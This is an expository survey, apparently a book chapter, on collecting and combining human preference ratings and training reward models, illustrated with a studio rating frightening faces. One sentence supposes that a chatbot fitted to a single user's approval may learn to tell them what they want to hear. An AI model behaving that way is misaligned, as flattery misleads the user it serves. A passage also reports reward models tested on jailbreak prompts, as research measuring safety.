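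*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) presents GazeReward, a system that adds estimates of readers' gaze to a reward model for text. For each word of a reply, the system estimates measures such as how long a reader's eyes would rest on it. The reward model receives these estimates along with the text and learns to predict which of two replies people preferred. With one language model as the base, adding the estimates raised accuracy from 65.9% to 70.2% on one collection of conversations and from 54.7% to 62.3% on another.

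However, GazeReward relied on two existing models, trained on separate eye-tracking experiments, to predict gaze from the text of those replies. It didn't record anyone reading them. The predictions may have added some general information about how people read, but they gave no new evidence about how any rater reacted. The researchers also didn't use the improved reward model to train a generator, so it is unclear whether it would have led to better replies.

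Attention does not necessarily indicate approval. Chang and colleagues found that page layout changed which words people looked at, even when the content was the same. The problem could be worse with frightening pictures, because people may stare at a horrible face or look away from it, and either reaction could mean that the picture frightened them. Facial expressions, another kind of implicit feedback, are more closely connected to emotion.

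### Choosing and checking raters

Hired raters need instructions, and both they and the buyer usually need practice. Lambert describes a small contract with a data company, worth about $500,000, in which ratings arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and the company use the first weeks to agree on what good ratings look like, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. This training makes ratings more consistent, but for a subjective quality it can also replace the raters' own reactions with the buyer's instructions. If a studio teaches its raters that fangs are frightening, for example, they may agree that fangs are frightening whether or not they feel frightened.

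Selecting raters has a similar effect. Chang and colleagues admitted only workers with a strong record on the crowdsourcing site, and 27 of them completed 80% of the tasks, so a model trained on those answers would mostly learn those workers' preferences.

Raters also respond to things that have little to do with quality. Lambert lists a reply's opening words, its length, its formatting, and whether it agrees with or flatters the reader. Agreement and flattery are a particular problem when people rate replies to their own questions. According to Lambert, the AI researcher John Schulman has asked whether someone else should do the rating, though that is impractical in a live conversation.

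An output's position can also affect ratings, so developers randomise it. This prevents a rater's preference for one side from consistently helping one generator, although the rater may still favour that side. Papadopoulos and colleagues placed each image on the left or right at random, and their participants showed no overall preference, choosing the left one 50.1% of the time.

Fatigue is harder to remove by randomising. Participants in the same study averaged 11 seconds per pair, so 60 pairs took about 11 minutes, with a break offered halfway. Commercial raters may work for hours, and tired raters have good reason to start clicking quickly.

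Careless rating is hard to detect when there is no right answer. A rater who finds dolls terrifying when nobody else does may be perfectly careful. So checks have to cover how people work as well as what they choose. Chang and colleagues asked workers to summarise each conversation and measured how much of the replies they had looked at. They removed 24 of their 83 workers, and those 24 had done 9.4% of the tasks. A studio could also show some pairs twice with the sides swapped, since a rater who keeps choosing the left-hand picture is probably not comparing the two.

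Some raters now use a chatbot to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the technology site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said contractors had been fired for using AI. One admitted using it and shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said it strictly prohibits the practice and removes anyone it catches.

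According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the people who review contractors' work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and must not tell contractors which signs they noticed. Most of these signs appear in written feedback, so a contractor who asks a chatbot which of two pictures is better and clicks on its answer leaves far fewer traces.

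These accounts come from a few anonymous contractors and don't establish how common the practice is. But it defeats the purpose of paying for human ratings, because the developer gets an AI judge's opinion labelled as a person's. It could also do more damage than careless rating. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output, and doubted this mattered much among hundreds of raters.

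A few careless or contrary raters do little harm when honest raters mostly agree. Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer face A to face B. If one rater in ten chooses at random, A's share falls to 77%, and if one in ten always picks the face they like less, it falls to 74%, so A still wins easily. Chatbot use can do more harm because a chatbot's preferences are likely to be similar each time. If many raters consult the same chatbot and it favours longer replies or brighter pictures, more ratings won't cancel out the error.

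### Quick liking and considered taste

Even an honest, rested rater may record only a passing reaction, whereas people often think of taste as a judgement that a person develops over years and can defend. On this view, a model trained on quick ratings learns what people like at a glance but not what they would come to admire.

Nguyen's *Why We Like Things* gives this objection some support from the history of design teaching. Josef Albers, who studied and taught at the Bauhaus design school in Germany, had students criticise one another's work before the teacher spoke. They learned to see more in an object and to explain what they saw. Nguyen also follows the philosopher Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant, in which judging something beautiful means weighing a private reaction against the imagined reactions of others and trying to win their agreement. Raters who only choose between two pictures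 don't have to explain their choice, consider how others would react or try to persuade them.

A rater's click can also reflect either careful thought or a guess. In the eye-tracking study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, people reported low confidence in about 10 of their 60 choices, and a standard preference dataset would have given those choices the same weight as the rest.

The literary scholar Leif Weatherby, whom Nguyen interviewed, points out that language models already contain judgements of taste, partly from literary criticism in their training data and partly from rating scales. But the objection is about which judgements the scales collect. Developers can collect different ones by asking better-informed people and giving them more time.

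The designer study suggests that this helps, but that hiring experts is not enough if they have to answer quickly. The same 21 professionals supplied every kind of feedback. When they chose between two screens in twelve seconds, the resulting model was the worst in the test. The two best of the four models trained on their feedback came from having them mark or repair a screen.

How well quick ratings work depends on what the output is for. A jump scare has to work immediately, so a quick reaction is close to what a horror studio wants to measure, and a critic's considered view might be a worse guide to the audience. But people live with a song or a building for years and may change their minds about it. Slower ratings by experts can capture more of that considered judgement, but the experts still judge at one moment, and their taste may differ from the public's. Their ratings also tend to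 leave out the reasons that might persuade someone else. Written comments preserve those reasons, but they did not improve the model in the designer study.

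## Combining ratings when people disagree

Several people have now rated each of the studio's faces, and they disagree. How the studio combines their ratings can change which face counts as the most frightening.

### Averages and majority votes

The simplest method is to average the ratings, but very different reactions can produce the same average. A face rated 5, 5, 1 and 1 for scariness averages 3, and so does a face that gets four 3s. The first terrifies half the raters and doesn't scare the rest, while the second mildly unsettles everyone, a difference that would matter to a horror studio.

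Averages are also less reliable when raters use the scale differently, as Ana and Ben did. The studio can subtract each rater's mean score before averaging, which removes the difference between generous and harsh raters. But if Ana happened to see tamer faces than Ben, her lower mean partly reflects the faces, and subtracting it removes that information too.

For pairs, the usual method is a majority vote, which hides how close the vote was. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that existing training methods treat a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. The effect builds up over many pairs. Suppose 60% of raters prefer gory faces to quiet, uncanny ones, and the studio collects votes on 100 pairs, each with one face of each kind. With enough raters per pair, the gory face wins nearly every vote, and the training data barely reflect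 the preference of the other 40%. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that majority voting silences minority views in this way, particularly on questions such as whether a text is toxic.

Majority votes may not produce a ranking, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose Ana ranks three faces A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Cal ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

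### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each face a score, s, and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If the scores are equal, each face wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring face a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

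Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons. The gap that makes the formula give 70% is

sA − sB = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

If B beats C in 6 of 10 comparisons, the gap between them is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Adding this to the gap between A and B gives about 1.26, so A should beat C about 78% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. Being able to estimate missing comparisons is useful because 1,000 faces make 499,500 possible pairs, and raters can compare only a small fraction of them.

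Real votes rarely fit together so neatly. If raters then compare A with C and A wins only 6 of 10, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. The usual solution is to choose the scores that make the observed votes most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood:

| Pair | Observed wins for the first face | Fitted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 63% |
| B against C | 60% | 53% |
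| A against C | 60% | 67% |

Only the differences between scores have meaning, because comparisons cannot determine anything else (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Adding 100 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged.

The formula also can't give a finite score to a face that wins every comparison, because only an infinite gap between scores gives a 100% chance of winning. Developers can prevent this by penalizing large scores.

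A more serious limitation is that the model cannot distinguish two kinds of disagreement. If A wins 70% of comparisons, every rater may pick A seven times in ten, or 70% of raters may always pick A and 30% always pick B. Both cases give a gap of 0.85. In the first, A is a slightly better choice for everyone, while in the second, nearly a third of the audience would be happier with B.

### Ties

The basic formula has no place for ties, so developers have to handle them separately. They can count each tie as half a win for both sides. If face A wins five comparisons, face B wins two, and three are ties, then A has 6.5 wins out of 10 and the gap is 0.62. Developers can also drop the ties, which leaves A with 5 wins out of 7. This raises the gap to 0.92 because it discards the evidence that some raters could barely tell which face was scarier.

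Ratings on a scale can hide ties too. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) had people rate images with a slider, which almost never gives two images exactly the same score. When their model predicted which of two images a person had rated higher, many of its mistakes were on pairs with nearly equal ratings. Leaving out those pairs raised its accuracy from about 66% to nearly 80%.

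A tie can also mean that both outputs are bad. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, found that most studies gave raters no way to say that neither output was good. For the studio, a separate "neither is frightening" button would prevent dull faces from being recorded as winners over even duller ones.

### Weighting raters by reliability

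If some raters are careless, the studio may want to count their answers less. The difficulty is that it doesn't know the right answers, so it can't mark anyone's work. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a version of this problem for patient records, where several observers might record different answers and nobody knew the patient's true one. Applied to pairs of faces, the method works roughly like this:

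1. Guess the true answer for each pair, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each answer when the guess says A, and when it says B. This produces a table of error rates for each rater.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each true answer, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

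When there are two possible answers and errors are equally likely in both directions, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% rater can outvote five 60% raters. This weighting has an advantage over majority voting when a few experts work alongside many novices.

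Huang and colleagues used the same idea to fine-tune language models. They allowed three answers (the first reply, the second or a tie) and estimated a table of error rates for each rater. They dropped pairs whose most probable answer was a tie. They weighted the remaining pairs in training according to how strongly the reliable raters agreed, with an evenly split pair still counting at least half as much as a unanimous one. They report that this worked better than standard training.

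But the method assumes that each pair has a "latent true preference", which can give badly misleading results for matters of taste. Suppose six raters always find the gory face scarier and four always find the uncanny one scarier. The first guess is that gore is the right answer for every pair. Step 2 then scores the six raters as always right and the four as always wrong, so step 3 gives gore a probability close to 1, despite the 6–4 split.

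A rater who matches the inferred answer half the time gets a weight of ln(1) = 0 and has no influence. A rater who matches it 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.85, so their vote for the uncanny face counts as evidence that the gory one is scarier. Reversing the votes makes sense if the rater has misread the instructions and is clicking the wrong button, but not if they find quiet faces more frightening than blood.

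Huang and colleagues say they mean the "true preference" only as a way to summarise conflicting votes, not as a single objectively correct answer. Still, the calculation treats every departure from it as an error.

### Telling error from taste

Raters can disagree for several reasons, which call for different responses. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists ambiguity in the material, real differences in people's perspectives, and problems with the task, such as unclear instructions or poor work. If some raters take "frightening" to mean "makes me jump" while others take it to mean "stays with me afterwards", the studio should rewrite the question before it blames the raters or decides that their tastes differ.

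Collecting more ratings can help because random mistakes tend to cancel out as the number of raters grows. A 55–45 split caused by noise around a shared preference should therefore still have a stable winner. But *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which people judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their disagreement persisted as more ratings came in, which noise alone couldn't explain. Disagreement about more subjective qualities, such as how scary a face is, very likely persists too.

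The most direct way to tell a stable preference from a guess is to ask the same person twice. A rater who picks the uncanny face on Monday and again on Thursday has a stable preference, while one who switches may have been guessing. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes work that used raters' consistency with themselves to separate stable opinions from noise. The studio can also check whether dissenters agree with one another, because people who share a taste tend to dissent on the same faces and careless raters usually don't. This check can fail, since raters who consult the same chatbot will also agree with one another.

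According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, OpenAI's researchers selected raters partly by how well they agreed, while Anthropic's did not, though they banned a few people whose work was very poor. Selecting for agreement makes sense if raters are supposed to apply a definition the company has written, but if the company wants to find out what people like, selecting this way excludes some of the people it needs to hear from.

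### How the majority's second choice can win

The Bradley–Terry model can give a surprising result when tastes differ, even if no raters are careless. Suppose 60% of raters rank three faces in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Raters see all three pairs equally often and always answer honestly.

| Face | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
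| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A beats each of the other two faces in 60% of comparisons, yet the fitted scores rank B first. B's score is about 0.31 higher than A's, so the model predicts that B would beat A in 58% of comparisons, when B actually wins 40%.

B comes first because everyone prefers it to C, and those unanimous wins raise its score. With the best-fitting scores, the formula predicts as many wins for each face as that face actually got. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the face with the most actual wins must have the highest score, no matter which faces it beat.

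Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this in general. The fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count if developers pool comparisons from people with different preferences, sample all pairs equally, have plenty of data, and use a reward model flexible enough to give any option any score. The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. With 100 raters, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, which is the same order as the win rates. A developer who pools comparisons this way is therefore using a voting rule, perhaps without realising it.

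B isn't necessarily a bad choice. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last, so a studio that wants to avoid boring a large part of its audience might prefer B. But the result depends on things that have nothing to do with how frightening A and B are:

- If the studio removes C, A wins by 60 to 40.
- If raters see the pair A and B three times as often as each of the other pairs, A comes first. At exactly twice as often, A and B tie.
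- If the generator makes a near-copy of A that everyone ranks just below the original, A's average win rate rises to 0.73 and B's falls to 0.6.

The last case matters because generators often produce near-copies, and they can change the winner without anyone changing their mind.

Raters can also change the result on purpose. If the 60% who like A falsely rank B last, B's win rate drops to 0.4 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Hired raters may not care enough to try, but a group of users who want to influence a popular product might.

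Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose the 20% of students who need the information each gain 10 points from it, and the rest, who find it annoying, each lose 1 point. Including it gains an average of 1.2 points per student, but 80% of students would prefer the response without it.

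Comparisons alone provably do not always contain enough information to recover average benefit, however they are analyzed. Numerical ratings could provide that information if everyone used the scale in the same way. But giving more weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome for everyone.

### What voting theory requires

Economists and political theorists have long judged voting rules by the conditions those rules satisfy, called axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one output to another, the preferred output gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of outputs, the scores put the outputs in that order.

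The example with three faces fails the second condition. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the scores should rank the faces A, B, C, but the model ranks them B, A, C. The example meets the first condition because B ranks above C.

Ge and colleagues showed that a simpler kind of reward model, which scores each output by a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, can fail both. This model can't set each face's score separately, because changing the weight on darkness changes the scores of all dark faces. If two faces differ only slightly, fitting the votes on other pairs may change the weights enough to reverse their order, even though every rater agreed about which was scarier.

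Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget, where pairs that are common or whose features differ a lot have more influence over the spending. They also found that more flexible formulas and small neural networks can fail in the same way. When they assumed that comparisons were spread evenly over all directions of difference and that the differences were equal in size, a weighted-sum model did match unanimous preferences, but it could still go against the majority.

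These proofs use examples built to produce failures, so they show that failures can happen but not how often real reward models make such mistakes. Unanimity is also rare when there are many raters. Hollender and Kraiczy were considering a different case, where a few written principles such as "be helpful" and "be harmless" act as the voters. One output could then be less helpful and more harmful than another and still get a higher score.

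Different ways of fitting the scores can reduce the problem. Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule for weighted-sum models that satisfies both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violated the conditions less often than the Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preference data. But even a perfect rule of this kind would leave the 40% with A, the face they like least. The axioms describe how to make one ranking for everyone, and some disagreements may require more than one ranking.

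### Ten thousand votes on chatbot replies

In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for a shared preference in 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where users vote on replies from two chatbots. They kept English prompts about creative or everyday matters that didn't call for technical accuracy, and removed cases where the user had called both replies bad. Users picked a winner in 79% of the comparisons and declared a tie in the rest. Two other people checked a sample of 50 and found both replies acceptable more than 92% of the time.

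The researchers then asked GPT-4o to suggest why someone might prefer each reply. This produced 95,511 different criteria, such as a preference for detail or for brevity. If people had a common taste, the criteria for winning replies should have differed from those for losing ones. But when the researchers sorted the criteria into two clusters by meaning, the clusters matched the winners and losers no better than chance. Jia and colleagues concluded that people have no unified preference on subjective questions.

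This result suggests, but doesn't prove, that users disagree with one another. The analysis pooled criteria from thousands of prompts, and everyone might want a long answer to one question and a short answer to another. To show that tastes differ, the researchers would need several people's votes on the same pair of replies.

Ordinary reward models also predicted these votes poorly. Seven of them picked the winner between 60% and 69% of the time. Their scores on a test that emphasised correctness varied more, from 59% to 84%, but models that were much better at recognising correct answers were not much better at predicting taste.

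The researchers' solution was a customisable reward model, which receives a written preference along with the two replies. A small version, with 4 billion parameters, picked the matching reply about 95% of the time, compared with about 84% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o had written each preference after seeing both replies, specifically to favour one of them, so the test measured whether the model could apply a stated preference. It did not test whether the model could infer an unstated one, which the ordinary models had failed to do.

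Still, when the researchers used the model to rank twelve chatbots, the order depended heavily on the criterion. Under a preference for depth and detail, DeepSeek-R1 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last. Under a preference for concise replies, they swapped places. An ordinary reward model gave a ranking closer to the one for depth and detail, which suggests that it favoured long replies. That ranking would serve a user who wants short answers badly, and the user would have no way of knowing why.

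### Whose ratings have counted

If people's tastes differ, the choice of raters matters as much as the formula for combining their ratings. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 95 papers on training language models with human feedback. In the 22 from 2014 to 2019, few researchers asked people directly what they preferred. Most used substitutes such as the length of a reply or its similarity to a human translation, and they usually assumed that preferences were stable and widely shared.

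Later studies used many more direct ratings, but most employed fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate the model. In one project at Anthropic, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. In a study of a model that answered questions using web sources, five people supplied half of the feedback. The raters were overwhelmingly English speakers in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with master's degrees. In at least 13 papers, the researchers did some of the work themselves, such as writing examples or judging results.

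These figures are from papers published up to early 2023, and companies have hired far more raters since then. But more raters may not add a wider range of tastes if they all come from similar places. People in different countries have voted differently even on scary faces.

Readers often couldn't tell who the raters were. Of the 50 more recent papers, only nine documented them well, for instance by giving a demographic breakdown. Kirk and colleagues recommend attaching an anonymous rater ID to every piece of feedback. This small change helps a lot, because without IDs nobody can tell whether 40% of raters consistently prefer uncanny faces or all of them are inconsistent.

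### Keeping the spread

Developers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the disagreement in the data. They can record how widely opinions vary, build a separate model for each group of people, or fit a personal reward model to each user. In the example with three faces, the first method would show that raters disagree about A but not about B. The group models would rank A first for one group and B first for the other, and a personal model would estimate each rater's ranking.

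Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the first method, which they call distributional preference learning. The reward model gives each output a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, it puts out a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures the spread. The chance that A beats B is then

P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. This can fit the votes on the three faces almost perfectly by giving A a very wide spread, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicted the wrong winner between A and B.

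The researchers trained an ordinary reward model and a distributional one, which predicts a range of scores for each reply, on feedback that Anthropic had collected. Some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, but the training data didn't show which. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The ordinary model ranked the harmful reply higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the distributional model when it ranked replies by the low end of their range. Ranking this way, the distributional model was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

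This method is the easiest to adopt because it needs no extra ratings and no information about the raters. A studio could use it to find faces that scare nearly everyone, or to set aside divisive ones for a closer look. But the spread doesn't show who likes which outputs, and always judging outputs by the low end of the spread would favour inoffensive ones. That is sensible when the risk is dangerous advice, but a horror film may need pictures that some people hate.

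### Models of groups

A group model can infer its groups from the ratings. *Beyond Majority Voting* clusters raters by how much they agree, so that it can model each cluster's view instead of only the largest cluster's. Raters have to judge enough of the same items for their agreement to be measured.

Developers can also define groups by age, nationality or other personal details. Maerten and colleagues averaged what their model had learned about people in each age group, then used those averages to steer an image generator. The pictures for younger people consistently had more saturated colours. General reward models often favour saturated colours too, and the researchers think this reflects the tastes of whoever supplied most of the training ratings.

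Group models need less data from each person than personal models do, and they can reveal minority preferences that a single score would hide. But a demographic average can be a poor guide to an individual. A group model based on age would give a 22-year-old who likes muted colours brighter pictures because other 22-year-olds like them, so it would still hide disagreement within the group.

### Personal reward models

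Fitting a separate reward model to each person seems impractical, because most people will rate only a few dozen pictures. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead use one network for all users. It scores each picture on 50 visual dimensions, which the researchers derived from about 500 attributes such as colour palette, composition and mood. Only the 50 weights, one for each dimension, differ between users. A picture's score for a user is the weighted total of its dimension scores, like the rubric score in AutoRubric-T2I. The researchers fit the weights to the user's past choices with the Bradley–Terry model.

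Even 50 weights are a lot to estimate from 15 choices, so the researchers split each weight into a shared part and a personal part, and penalise large personal parts. The estimate of a new user's taste starts close to the average and moves away from it only as their choices show a difference.

In a test on 631 people from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of choices between generated images, the personal model predicted people's unseen choices about 77% of the time, compared with about 70% for a version that gave everyone the same weights. The personal model was 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more accurate at every level of data, from people with 11 to 20 past comparisons to those with more than 60. However, 390 of the 631 people had more than 60 past comparisons, which is more than many users would be willing to provide.

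Bai and colleagues then used the personal scores to steer an image generator. They adjusted the random noise from which each picture starts and left the generator's parameters unchanged. An AI judge chose the personalised picture over the ordinary one 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The judge inferred each user's taste from ten of their past choices, and the users never saw the pictures. General measures of image quality hardly changed, so the judge was probably responding to personal style rather than overall quality.

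Maerten and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,000 generated images from around 200 people, with about 15 people rating each image. Their model needs a new user to rate 15 images. It then finds people in the training data with similar taste and combines what it has learned about them.

For new users, the model predicted which of two images they had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, a general reward model. Such a small gain could come from training on pictures more like the test images. Pairs where users disagreed are a better test, because a model that gives everyone the same answer can do no better than 50% on them. On these pairs, the personal model was right 61% of the time for people in its training data and 55% for new ones, which suggests it had learned something about individual taste, but not much from 15 ratings.

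In a blind test, people then compared pictures that the researchers had optimised in different ways. The results are on the Elo scale, which is the Bradley–Terry model in different units:

| Picture | Elo score |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the person judging it | 1065 |
| Optimised for someone else | 1038 |
| Not optimised | 1016 |

A picture optimised for the viewer would beat an unoptimised one in about 57% of comparisons and one optimised for someone else in about 54%. So roughly half of the improvement came from changes that people liked in general. The test covered only six people's tastes, and all six had supplied ratings for training, so new users would probably benefit less.

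Some methods avoid fitting a model to each user. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that takes a few of a person's past choices, generates likely reasons for them, and uses those reasons to evaluate new pictures. The customisable models that Jia and colleagues built for text need no past choices if the user can state a preference. This works well for a preference like "keep it short", but it would work less well for fear, since many people can't say why one face frightens them more than another.

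Personal models also carry risks that a single average doesn't. Bai and colleagues warn that a record of someone's choices, or even the weights fitted to those choices, could reveal sensitive information, and that personalised pictures could reinforce a user's biases or include harmful content. A list of someone's fears is especially personal, and could help others manipulate them. A chatbot fitted to one person's approval may also learn to tell them what they want to hear.

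Personal scores don't resolve disagreements when everyone has to see the same thing. A streaming service can show different faces to different subscribers, but a studio that prints one poster has to choose one. If the studio fine-tunes its generator on a single pooled score, the generator may stop producing the faces that the minority liked.

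## Reward models that predict human judgement

To build a reward model from comparisons, developers start with a network that already handles pictures or text and replace its last layer.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The researchers removed the layer that scores every possible next word and trained the model to put out a single number instead. By the last layer, the network has read the prompt and the reply and turned them into a long list of numbers, h. In the usual design, a small new layer gives each of these a weight and adds them up:

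score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Training adjusts these weights, and usually some or all of the network below them, using pairs of outputs for the same prompt. The network scores each output separately, and the training algorithm tries to lower this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred − score of rejected)

Here σ stands for the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between the two scores into the chance that the preferred output wins.

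If the preferred face scores 2 points higher than the other, the model gives it an 88% chance of winning and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, its chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training raises the preferred face's score and lowers the other's in proportion to the probability the model gave the other face, so the second case has about seven times the effect of the first. This speeds up learning when the model is wrong, but it also gives extra influence to raters' mistaken clicks.

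A reward model can also memorise its training data. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine replies to each prompt. Nine replies make 36 comparisons, and each reply appears in eight of them. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, the model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it learned the particular replies and did worse on new ones. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once solved the problem.

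### What accuracy means

A reward model's accuracy is the share of new pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output that people preferred. Random guessing gets 50%, and a model can't reach 100% because raters disagree with one another. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time.

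A model's accuracy can exceed these rates of agreement between raters. Suppose that in every pair, 75% of raters prefer the same face. Two raters then agree in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of comparisons, while a model that always picks the more popular face matches a randomly chosen rater 75% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy equals the rate at which two raters agree.

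Real data fall somewhere between these cases. If two random raters agree in a fraction a of comparisons, the best possible accuracy at predicting one rater's choice lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

For the 72.6% agreement among the contractors, this gives a range of 73% to 84%.

The limit also depends on whether the "right" answers in the test come from single raters or a majority vote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the majority choice of three labellers did so 77% of the time. A majority vote contains less random error, so it is easier to predict. In the example where 75% of raters prefer the same face, a model that always picks that face would match a single rater 75% of the time and a majority of three 84% of the time.

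### ImageReward

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early general-purpose reward model for images. The researchers selected 10,000 varied prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts from real users, each with four to nine generated images. An annotation company helped them recruit raters, most of whom had been to college. Applicants took a test, and the researchers rejected those whose judgements agreed poorly with their own and with those of other raters.

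For each prompt, a rater worked through three stages:

1. The rater put the prompt into a category, such as people or food, and flagged it if it was unclear or harmful.
2. The rater scored each picture from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity, which meant that objects looked right and the picture was pleasing. The rater also ticked boxes for problems such as blur or deformed bodies.
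3. The rater dragged the pictures into five slots from best to worst, with at most two in a slot. The software refused a ranking that contradicted the rater's earlier scores.

Inspectors checked the work and sent invalid answers to someone else. After two months the researchers had usable rankings for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 comparisons. Only one person ranked the pictures for each prompt.

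When criteria conflicted, ImageReward's instructions for raters usually put fidelity and harmlessness ahead of matching the prompt, and harmful pictures included those that "cause psychological discomfort when seen". Raters would therefore usually rank a face that disturbed them below one that didn't. They could also skip tasks that made them uncomfortable, including those that involved horror. A horror studio that used ImageReward to score its faces would probably be selecting against the disturbing ones it wanted.

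The researchers built their model on BLIP, a network already trained on pictures and captions. BLIP combines information about the picture and the prompt, and a small added network turns the result into a score. The model overfitted quickly, so they kept 70% of BLIP's main layers fixed and trained the rest.

ImageReward picked the preferred picture in 65.1% of 6,399 test comparisons, compared with 54.8% for CLIP and 57.4% for an aesthetic predictor. The comparisons came from raters who agreed relatively well with the researchers.

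ImageReward's accuracy seems low, but the raters were hard to predict. On a separate set of 778 pairs, two raters agreed 65.3% of the time, and the model agreed with a rater equally often. With that much agreement, the best possible accuracy is somewhere between 65% and 78%, so ImageReward may have been close to the limit or well short of it. Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%.

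A reward model that often misjudges individual pairs can still be useful, because many of its errors cancel out when its scores are averaged. Xu, Liu and colleagues ranked six image generators by their average ImageReward score and got the same order as human judges did. CLIP's top-ranked generator was fourth in the human ranking. Given eight images, ImageReward chose the human favourite 39.6% of the time, compared with 27.2% for CLIP and 12.5% for guessing. The researchers then used its scores to fine-tune Stable Diffusion.

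### HPSv3

ImageReward soon went out of date. On pairs that included newer generators, its accuracy was only 58.6%, according to Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*. Their replacement learned from a much larger collection, with 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons. (The paper also gives 1.5 million as the number of training pairs.)

The collection includes 57,759 real photographs as well as pictures from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. To choose the photographs, the researchers scored a larger set with an automatic aesthetic predictor and kept the top 10% in each category. An AI model captioned them, and generators made new pictures from the captions so that people could compare real photographs with generated ones. The researchers treat the photographs as an upper bound on quality, which makes sense for a picture of a lake but less for a cartoon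 or a monster.

They also collected labels differently. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, except for pairs from Midjourney, where the researchers used the choices of its own users. To qualify, a rater had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 test pairs that professional artists had judged. The researchers trained only on pairs for which their measure of confidence among raters exceeded 95%.

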